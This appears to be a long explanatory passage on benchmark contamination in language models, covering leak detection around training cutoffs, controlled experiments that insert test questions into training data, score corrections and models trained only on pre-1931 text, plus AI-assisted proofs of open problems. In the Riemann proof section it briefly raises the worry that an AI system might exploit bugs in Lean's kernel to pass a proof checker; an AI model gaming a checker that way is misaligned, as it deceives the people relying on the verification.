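If accuracy does not fall after a model's training cutoff, the data may still have leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from mathematics and physics papers posted online over 26 months. For the first kind, OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems into 1,643 multi-step problems. Across eight models, accuracy on these problems averaged 2.2 points higher after the cutoff than before it. For the second kind, o4-mini blanked out important words in the papers' abstracts and the models had to fill them in. On these, accuracy fell after the cutoff by about 4 to 5 points for three older models and by 1 to 2 points for three newer ones.

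Both kinds of question drew on papers from the same pool, so about the same material had leaked for each. Only the fill-in questions kept the original wording, and only they showed the drop.

Terry Zhang and colleagues then had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems published after their training cutoffs, but they showed no clear drop on the reworded ones. With 400 problems, a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Rewording doesn't always remove the drop. In a similar experiment with questions about news events, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

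To see why rewording has this effect, the team turned to OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers known to be in it. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer, to rank 10,000 documents. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in questions and 17.5 percent of the generated problems. Rewording apparently stops a question from triggering recall of the source. Reworded items are therefore useful for estimating what a model can do without recall, but not for finding out whether the originals had leaked.

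### Testing several models on the same items

Changing difficulty affects every model that takes the test, while a leak at a particular cutoff affects only models with that cutoff. An evaluator can therefore correct for difficulty with a second model, as with private test sets, as long as this control's own cutoff lies elsewhere:

leakage = (target's accuracy before − after) − (control's accuracy before − after)

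where "before" and "after" refer to the target's cutoff in both brackets. The control doesn't have to be as good as the target, but its scores have to react to newer questions in the same way.

Zhang and Stadie applied this method to LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Their controls had cutoffs later than all the problems, which may seem odd, because the controls could have memorized everything. But they could have done so equally on both sides of the target's cutoff, so their scores had no reason to jump there. The table gives the leakage estimates in percentage points when the evaluators pretended that each date in turn was the cutoff:

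| Model (real cutoff) | Oct 2023 | Apr 2024 | May 2024 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2024 | Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Oct 2023) | **+9.0** | −5.0 | −4.8 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Apr 2024) | +1.7 | **+9.5** | +6.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 | +12.8 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, and each is at that model's own cutoff. The +12.8 is very imprecise because few problems remained after that date. Harder contests can't explain a jump that comes in October 2023 for one model and in April 2024 for another, so this is good evidence of a leak.

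Results for newer models were less clear. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2 showed no jump at their cutoffs. A DeepSeek model's only significant jumps came two or three months before its stated cutoff, which might mean solutions from that spring had leaked or the date was wrong. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points. Leaked answers should not make a model worse, so the newer problems must have affected GPT-5 and its controls differently, and the calculation doesn't work for that pair.

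The choice of control also mattered in forecasting. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with GPT-5, chosen because its scores changed over time in a similar way. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055. A weak model gains little from knowing about recent events, so the calculation counts the stronger model's legitimate knowledge as a leak.

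They did find a jump for GPT-5.5. Their controls were forecasts that two related OpenAI models had submitted before the events, which cannot contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it. The largest jump at dates where no model had a cutoff was 0.048. The estimate depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, but it is the best evidence of a leak in their tests of recent models. For the other leading models, they could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

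### Reading or remembering?

Economists use language models to forecast growth or inflation from central bank statements. A model given a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 may have been trained on text reporting that inflation rose in 2022, so its forecast may rest on memory rather than on the statement. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar and colleagues tried to measure that memory, using the 429 statements and sets of minutes that the Fed's interest-rate committee released between February 2000 and January 2026.

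The training data of their comparison models could not have included the outcomes. ChronoGPT is a family of 26 small models, each trained only on text written up to the end of one year, from 1999 to 2024. A document from 2015, for example, went to the model whose training text ended in 2014. The team compared these models with seven ordinary open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

To test memory, the researchers gave each model only the name of a quarter, such as the second quarter of 2014, and no document. The model had to answer whether the first official estimate of US growth for that quarter was above or below 2 percent a year. The test covered 100 quarters. The model's score for each was the difference between the log-probabilities it gave to "above" and "below".

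The team summarized these scores with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen quarter of strong growth gets a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one. Suppose three strong quarters score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and two weak ones score 0.4 and 0.1. The strong quarter scores higher in five of the six possible strong-weak pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing averages 0.5, which is the usual baseline.

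An AUC of 0.5 was the wrong baseline here because a model's predictions can differ from random guesses even when it has no information about individual quarters. Suppose growth was strong in 50 percent of the quarters in the first half of the period and in 70 percent of those in the second half. A model that gives "above" a higher probability throughout the second half, and has no other information, gets an AUC of 0.60. Another model might favor the first half and score below 0.5.

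Among the comparison models, the ChronoGPT model whose training text ended in 2011 had an AUC of 0.64. The study describes this as the score of a model that cannot know the answers, which is not quite accurate, since 47 of the 100 outcomes were public before the end of 2011. On the outcomes from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known, it got 0.60. Models with later cutoffs got 0.66 on 37 outcomes they could not have known and 0.70 on 21. One from a second family got 0.33 on 17. With so few outcomes these figures are rough, but they show that an AUC of 0.65 does not prove that a model remembered the answers.

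The seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The ChronoGPT models together scored 0.48 when each answered only about quarters after its training text ended. Six of the seven ordinary models did better than that by a statistically significant margin, even after a correction for making seven comparisons. So most of them seem to need only a date to recall which years had strong growth.

This comparison still mixes memory with size and general ability. The ChronoGPT model trained up to the end of 2024 could have seen all but one of the outcomes, and it scored 0.64. The ordinary models beat it by 0.02 to 0.19, but none of those differences was significant after the same correction. The smallest ordinary model, about the same size as the ChronoGPT model, beat it by only 0.02. The study can't show whether the larger models have memorized more than the ChronoGPT model has.

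The study left several other questions unanswered. A model that remembers outcomes should do better on those it could have seen than on later ones. The team could check this in five models, three from ChronoGPT and two from the second family. The difference in performance ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every interval included zero. The team also couldn't tell whether models remember individual quarters or only good and bad years, because few years contained both strong and weak quarters.

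A second memory test failed. The team gave the models the dates of 74 interest rate changes and asked whether the Fed had raised or lowered rates each time. Models that couldn't know the answers scored up to 0.79, for reasons the team could not identify, so the team drew no conclusion from the test. Without those models for comparison, one ordinary model's score of 0.95 would have looked like clear proof of memory.

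Finally, Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether memory improved real forecasts. A statistical program estimated growth in the current quarter from economic data and each model's reading of the latest Fed document. It made 150 monthly forecasts covering 50 quarters. With ordinary models, the typical error ranged from 0.9 percent larger to 3.4 percent smaller than with the ChronoGPT models. But the smallest improvement the test could reliably detect was 8.8 to 13.1 percent, depending on the model.

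Two unusual years, 2020 and 2021, dominated the results. Without 2021, the ordinary models did slightly worse than ChronoGPT, and without 2020 they did as well or better. The forecasting program also predicted growth no better than the average of past growth rates did. This part of the study had too little data to show whether leaked outcomes do harm in forecasting, so the team recommends testing memory directly, against models that cannot know the outcome.

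### A proof that nobody could have copied

Evaluators can avoid uncertainty about cutoffs by using a problem nobody has solved. If the model solves it, the answer can't have been in the training data. The result still depends on the solution being right and on nobody having found it before.

The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing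 proofs that a computer can check.

Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. People checking the proof then have only a few questions to answer, however long it is. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reported a day after the release that volunteers had answered four of them.

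They first checked that the code stated the right theorem. The definition came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof. Next, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools then confirmed that the proof's final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement, since a valid proof of a slightly different claim would be worthless. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages went through every step of the exported file.

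The last check guards against faults in Lean itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that researchers using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hadn't seen a system do so unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. His checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

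So the hypothesis is proved, and anyone can confirm this without trusting Anthropic. Outsiders have no comparable way to confirm a score on a private test.

### Was there an earlier solution?

Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. The best evidence that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new is the problem's fame. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof, and specialists had searched for one for more than 150 years. Anyone who had a correct proof had strong reasons to publicize it. The training data certainly contained failed proofs, but the checkers would have rejected a copy of one.

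Two results in computer science also contradicted assumptions that other researchers had relied on. In the 3SUM problem, a program must determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³. Computer scientists had made it a standard assumption that no method could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

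The improvement is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1 percent of the running time, assuming each step takes no longer than before. But the result is strong evidence that the AI reasoned its way to something new, because a model repeating its training data on these problems would have replied that no faster method was likely to exist.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the connections with the lowest total weight that link all the points of a network. On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method that always solves it in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that AI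 had "entirely generated" the main ideas. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

Obscure problems are more likely to have a solution that was overlooked. A problem may be listed as open only because the compiler didn't know of a solution, or because someone solved it in another field under another name. To rule this out, researchers have to search the literature by meaning as well as by wording, and ask specialists in neighbouring fields. They should also check whether the model searched the web while it worked, and if so, what it read. If few people have studied a problem, a literature search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that it was unsolved, because others probably wouldn't have noticed a solution either.

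Even when nobody had solved a problem, the training data may have supplied much of the method. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster had described his and Alpöge's progress on the same problem, which built on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so a result that does so can still be a generalization. But its reliance on earlier work affects how well it predicts a model's success on problems that have no such work to build on.

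It is still hard to say how much of the Riemann proof was new. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Until mathematicians understand the argument, they can't say which parts come from published work.

The proof was also the joint work of an expert and a model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The spanning tree result is better evidence of what a model can do with little help, since its authors say they contributed hardly anything to the main ideas.

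### New answers from an old technique

Recent records for elliptic curves show a more modest kind of generalization. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

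The record curves can't have leaked, because no one had ever written them down. They are good evidence that AI can help people carry out a known method better or for longer than before. They are little evidence that it can invent a new method, since the technique had been public for twenty years. The 3SUM and spanning tree results are stronger evidence of invention, because those problems needed a new method.

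### The failures nobody reports

One correct solution to an open problem refutes the claim that language models can only repeat their training data, just as one flask of broth that stayed clear in untreated air refuted the claim that air alone produces life. But it doesn't show how often models succeed. Five solved problems could come from ten attempts or ten thousand, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts. They also tend to choose problems they expect a model to do well on.

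To estimate a success rate, evaluators need to fix a list of open problems in advance, give each model the same amount of time and computing power, and report every attempt. They could use Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, since it comes with programs that check proposed solutions. The rate would still apply only to problems whose solutions a program can check. It would also start low and be hard to interpret, because nobody knows beforehand how difficult an unsolved problem is or whether it can be solved.

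## Models trained with the leaked text put in or left out

Researchers who train their own models can measure what a model would have scored without the leaked text, rather than infer it from a finished model. They train two models that are alike except for the suspected text and give both the same test, much as Pasteur compared an upright flask with a tipped one. If the scores differ by more than they would between two training runs on the same data, the suspected text caused the difference.

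Jiandong Shao and colleagues did this by removing translations from their training data and then putting them back. Each such comparison takes another training run. A researcher can avoid the extra run by randomly choosing half of a benchmark's questions, adding them to the training data of a single model, and comparing its accuracy on the two halves, which differ in difficulty only by chance. But if training on one half also helped with the other, this comparison understates the effect, and the researcher can detect that only by training a second model on none of the questions.

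### The Hubble pairs

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) combined both designs. They trained pairs of open models on English web text. The standard model in each pair trained on that text alone, while the perturbed model trained on almost the same text in the same order, plus inserted passages that included benchmark questions with their answers. In the largest pair, each model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The team randomly chose whether to insert each question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the passages to be inserted, so that existing copies would not add to these counts. The insertions made up only 0.016 percent of the 500 billion tokens, and the perturbed models did no worse than the standard ones on general tests.

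In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. Johnny Wei and colleagues used the larger pair for their tests of Min-K%, and also to measure how much a leak inflates a whole score. They put together tests of 500 questions, 30 percent of them leaked, and compared the result with the standard model's score on the same questions. Dividing the inflation by 0.3 gives the average gain per leaked question. All figures are in percentage points:

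| Benchmark | Inflation, 16 copies | Gain per leaked question | Inflation, 64 or 256 copies | Gain per leaked question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 3.0 | 10 | 4.6 | 15 |
| MMLU | 6.4 | 21 | 13.1 | 44 |
| PopQA | 11.6 | 39 | 24.0 | 80 |

The gains are approximate because the published figures are typical errors, which are slightly higher than the average inflation. PopQA asks for obscure facts, which a model either knows or doesn't, so a leak helps a great deal. A leak has less room to help on WinoGrande, where each question has only two options and a model that guesses already gets half of them right. For MMLU questions that appeared once in the training data, the typical error was 1.8 points, so the gain per question was at most about 6 points.

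Zhang and Stadie reanalysed Hubble's published scores and found that a few copies of the leaked text had a larger effect on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens than on the one trained on 500 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens gained much only when the text was repeated many times. They also advise caution about results from only a few copies, because differences in difficulty between the groups of questions could affect scores about as much as four copies do. Comparing each group with the standard model's answers to the same questions removes that problem, but not the ordinary variation between training runs, and Hubble has only one run of each kind.

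The model pairs also show whether memorizing some questions helps with others. On questions that neither model had seen, the perturbed models mostly did no better than the standard ones, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande they did worse. Many of its sentences come in near-identical pairs with different answers, and the perturbed models did especially badly on the partner of a leaked sentence, as one would expect if they had memorized the leaked sentence with its answer. When WinoGrande questions were leaked with lettered options but the test asked the model to fill in the blank, accuracy fell as the number of leaked copies rose.

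The Hubble team also trained models on paraphrases. Models that had seen only paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. But with invented biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many different wordings recalled facts from a name alone better than the one trained on repeated exact copies.

The MMLU result seems to conflict with Spiesberger's finding that reworked programming exercises helped Olmo 3 with the originals. The results probably differ because of how the models were trained. Olmo 3 was already a finished model when it was trained on worked solutions, whereas Hubble's questions were a tiny part of its pretraining text and came with only an answer.

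### Copies of the MATH test

MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, requires a model to write out a solution, not just prefer the right option as on a multiple-choice test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied leaks of this kind of test in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test, with a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

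With ten copies or fewer, the models scored barely higher than clean ones, which solved almost nothing. With around 100 copies, they scored at or near the maximum. One copy of the test has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2 percent of its training text. That is more than a hundred times the share of all the insertions in Hubble's larger corpus.

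The team then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.04 percent at every dose. The models had memorized the solutions and learned nothing that carried over to the altered problems. But models this small can't do competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a larger model would learn nothing from the same text.

A single copy had a clearer effect on the loss, which measures how well the model predicts the official solutions. The team fitted a standard formula to the losses of models of different sizes:

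loss = E + C₀ × (computation)^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, and C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss approaches it. For models trained on clean text, the fitted E was 3.594. Almost every model trained with one copy of the test in its data had a loss below that. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, if the formula holds, one copy can lower the loss more than unlimited extra computation on clean text would.

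The conclusion depends on the estimated floor, an extrapolation from five small models. At a loss of 3.594, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of less than 3 percent. Unlimited training on clean web text should do better than that, so the true floor is probably lower. The experiment still shows that a leak can improve a model's predictions well before it raises the score.

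Memorized solutions are also fragile. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks each token with the probability the model assigned to it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Longer solutions are harder to reproduce because one wrong token can make the model depart from the stored text. A model that picks the stored token 99 percent of the time reproduces 100 tokens without error in 37 percent of attempts, but 400 tokens in only 2 percent.

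The team suggests sampling at high temperatures to separate memorization from real ability. Random sampling also spoils solutions the model didn't memorize, so an evaluator would need to compare it with a model of similar skill trained without the leaked text. The clean models in this study can't serve that purpose because their scores were already close to zero.

Further training can also expose a leak. When the team fine-tuned its models on MATH's separate set of training problems, clean and lightly contaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions, while models trained on more than ten copies of the leaked text got worse. These models still learned something general, because they usually improved on problems with changed numbers. But they also forgot some of the memorized solutions, which hurt their predictions more than the learning helped. A drop in a model's test score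 after training on relevant problems may therefore mean that the model is forgetting leaked solutions.

During this work, the researchers ran a simple positive control on the grading program. They gave the widely used software MATH's own reference solutions, and it marked only about 70 percent of them correct. They worked with the software's developers to fix the fault.

### Leaks that fade

In most of these experiments, the test questions were scattered throughout training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training continues long after the leak. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks and inserted different groups of them up to 144 times, keeping 10,000 questions out. They measured training in "Chinchillas". One Chinchilla is about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study found to be the best use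 of a fixed computing budget.

Models trained for one Chinchilla gained a lot from the leak. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Parameters | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

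The team then trained the smallest model for much longer and put all the leaked questions between its first and second Chinchilla. After one more Chinchilla of clean text, the leaked questions still raised accuracy, however many times the model had seen them. After five more, the advantage was gone, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. The margins of error were about one or two points, so an effect that small could have been missed.

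The effect of the leak faded completely only if the clean text that followed was new. When the team instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens after the leak, the effect stopped fading partway, and the model continued to predict the leaked questions better than the rest.

Bordt and colleagues also tested a larger model, the open 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B. They took a partly trained version, inserted four benchmarks four times each, and resumed its normal training. Accuracy first rose by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. A gain of about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and there was no significant difference on the other two benchmarks.

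Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each update. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, and λ is the decay setting, the direct contribution of an old update is multiplied by (1 − γλ) at each step, so roughly e^(−γλT) of it remains after T steps. With γ at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, about 5 percent remains after 100,000 steps. Leaks faded faster than this in the experiments, so the team treats the formula as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models too large to experiment on. By that estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training text, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent.

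### Size, dose and timing

One copy of a test can matter in one study, while the effect of 144 copies can vanish in another. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that how much of a test a model memorizes depends on the model's capacity, measured by its number of parameters, and on how much memorizing the test would reduce the total training loss. That reduction depends on the test's share of the training text, which they call the dose. Training adjusts a limited number of parameters to lower the loss over the whole text, so it tends not to use them to memorize a passage that hardly affects the total.

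This fits most of the evidence. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models memorized questions after fewer copies than its 1-billion-parameter models, and the same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training text than in 100 billion. In the MATH experiments, extra training on fresh text also weakened the leak's effect. This also explains why one copy left a visible trace in the MATH experiments but was almost undetectable in Hubble's largest model. One copy of the MATH test made up 0.02 percent of the training text for the largest model in the MATH experiments. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, the same share would take about 2,200 copies.

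The timing of the leaked text matters as well as the dose. The Hubble team trained six models with 1 billion parameters on text with insertions confined to different parts of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. A model given them only in the last quarter retained more than one given them throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread evenly over training, but the copies were placed at random, so few questions would have had all of theirs near the end.

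An investigator cannot predict a question's effect on the score just from how many times it appeared in the training data. The investigator would also want to know how much text the model trained on, how large the model is, and when during training the copies appeared.

### Correcting a score with planted questions

Deliberate leaks can also help correct a test score. Johnny Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" the training data by inserting some test questions at random and recording which ones. Since the developers know which of those questions the model has seen, they can work out how a detector's readings relate to memorization. They can then use that relationship to estimate what the model would have scored on the rest of the test without a leak.

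Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let c be the estimated probability that the question leaked, and q the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without a leak. For a test of n questions, three of the possible estimates are:

naive = Σy / n

weighted = Σ(1 − c)y / Σ(1 − c)

combined = Σ[cq + (1 − c)y] / n

The naive estimate is the ordinary score. The weighted estimate gives less weight to questions that are more likely to have leaked. The combined estimate keeps questions that may have leaked, but mostly replaces the model's answers to them with a prediction of how it would have done without the leak.

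Suppose a test has ten questions. Three look leaked, with c = 0.9 and q = 0.4, and the model answers all three correctly. The other seven look clean, with c = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and the model answers four correctly.

The naive score is 7/10, or 0.70. The weighted estimate uses a weight of 0.1 for each suspicious question and 0.9 for each clean-looking one. The weights of the correctly answered questions add up to 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.9, and the weights of all ten questions add up to 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.9 = 6.6, so the weighted score is 3.9/6.6, or about 0.59.

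In the combined estimate, each suspicious question contributes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. Each clean-looking question contributes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 if the model got it right and 0.05 if it didn't. The total for the ten questions is 3 × 0.46 + 4 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.05 = 5.33, so the estimate is 0.53. This is lower than the weighted estimate because the suspicious questions are harder, and the weighted method in effect assumes they are about as difficult as the rest.

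To get c, the team runs a detector such as Min-K% and fits a curve with two adjustable numbers that turns its readings into probabilities. To get q, it uses the confidence of a different model, such as Qwen3 8B, as a guide to how hard the question is. Such detectors are near chance on questions seen once and near perfect on those seen 64 times or more, so they tend to fail where there is least to correct. These are the typical errors in the estimated MMLU score, in percentage points, when 30 percent of the questions had leaked:

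| Estimate | Leaked at random, 1 copy | Leaked at random, 16 copies | Leaked at random, 64 or 256 copies | Only easy questions leaked | Only hard questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The last two columns, which also involve 64 or 256 copies, show when the corrections go wrong. If only easy questions leaked, the model would have answered nearly all of them correctly anyway, so the ordinary score is almost exact and both corrections make it worse. If only hard questions leaked, the ordinary score is too high by about 29 points, close to the maximum of 30, so the leak must have turned almost all of those questions from wrong to right. Both corrections help, but large errors remain. A developer would need some idea of which questions tend to leak before trusting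 either correction.

Fitting the weighted estimate's curve took only about ten planted questions because the curve has few adjustable numbers, while predicting q took several hundred. A curve fitted on planted Wikipedia passages often worked for benchmarks too. For example, it cut the error on heavily leaked PopQA questions from 24.0 to 5.8 points, but it slightly worsened the MMLU estimate at 16 copies.

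The simulation is easier than real cases in two ways. All its leaks are exact copies, with none of the reworded text that most filters miss. It also uses the standard model's answers to clean questions, which removes the random differences between the two training runs.

Another experiment with planted leaks shows that rewording test questions can hide a leak from an audit. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit that measures the gap between a model's results on original and paraphrased questions, then subtracts the gap found in a clean version of the model. Researchers tried it on models they had fine-tuned on known text. The adjusted gap was −0.012, close to zero, for models trained on a benchmark's legitimate practice questions. It averaged 0.187 for models trained on the test itself, though it varied widely. For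 models trained on paraphrases of the test, it was −0.091, so the audit missed the leak.

### Leaving out everything modern

Researchers can also leave the suspected text out of training, but for a modern benchmark it is hard to be sure they have removed every copy and paraphrase. Some teams avoid the problem by training only on text written before the benchmark's subject existed.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent of its 54 billion training tokens come from digitized books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

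Digitized copies of old books contain a lot of modern text. Libraries add ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes to their scans, and later editors add introductions and footnotes. One earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, wrote "Digitized by Google". The TypewriterLM team used rules to remove such notes, along with web addresses and publishers' details. The talkie team trained a program to recognize documents with anachronistic runs of words and removed those documents.

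The table compares the two models with two modern ones on school science questions (ARC) and on choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag). Random guessing scores about 25 percent correct on each test.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
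| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

ARC-Easy and HellaSwag provide better evidence of TypewriterLM's reasoning ability than ARC-Challenge does. TypewriterLM scored well above chance on both, and its training text could have contained few, if any, of the questions. Luo and colleagues take its ARC-Challenge score, which is about equal to GPT-2 XL's, as a sign of real reasoning ability, but this is weak evidence because both models scored barely above chance.

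The gap between old and modern models doesn't measure how much leaked questions help the modern ones, because leaving out everything written after 1913 also leaves out modern science, modern vocabulary and most of the text that exists. To make the comparison closer, the talkie team trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models had similar results on language and arithmetic.

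Some of the remaining difference comes from bad scans. In the talkie team's tests, models learned only about 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised that figure to about 70 percent.

Luo and colleagues picked HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite them in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Some of Qwen's fall could reflect memorized wording that no longer matched, but the unfamiliar prose is enough to explain it, and TypewriterLM's rise suggests that style also affects scores.

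### A model from 1930 writes Python

The talkie team also tested whether models trained on old text could write Python without having seen any code in training. Nobody had written code in Python, or in any other programming language for digital computers, by 1930. The team gave the models a few sample Python functions, then a problem from the HumanEval benchmark, and allowed 100 attempts per problem.

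The models solved some of the problems, and larger ones solved slightly more, but they did far worse than models trained on web text. Every correct answer was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

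Levine and colleagues suggest that talkie understood the idea of an inverse function. It may have, but it could also have found the right edit by chance. A model that makes the right edit in 1 percent of its attempts has a 63 percent chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. A better test would count how often talkie makes other one-character edits, and would include codes that can't be undone by reversing a sign. The result is still good evidence of some generalization, because talkie worked out enough of an unknown notation from a few examples to write valid programs in it.

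### The president of 1936

Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", but the same announcement contains a counterexample. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. A model might have guessed Roosevelt's name, because he was already a well-known politician in 1930, but not the laws.

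According to a caption, this answer came from the 13-billion-parameter model, while the main text mentions such knowledge in an earlier 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model certainly had information it shouldn't have had, since according to the text it also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

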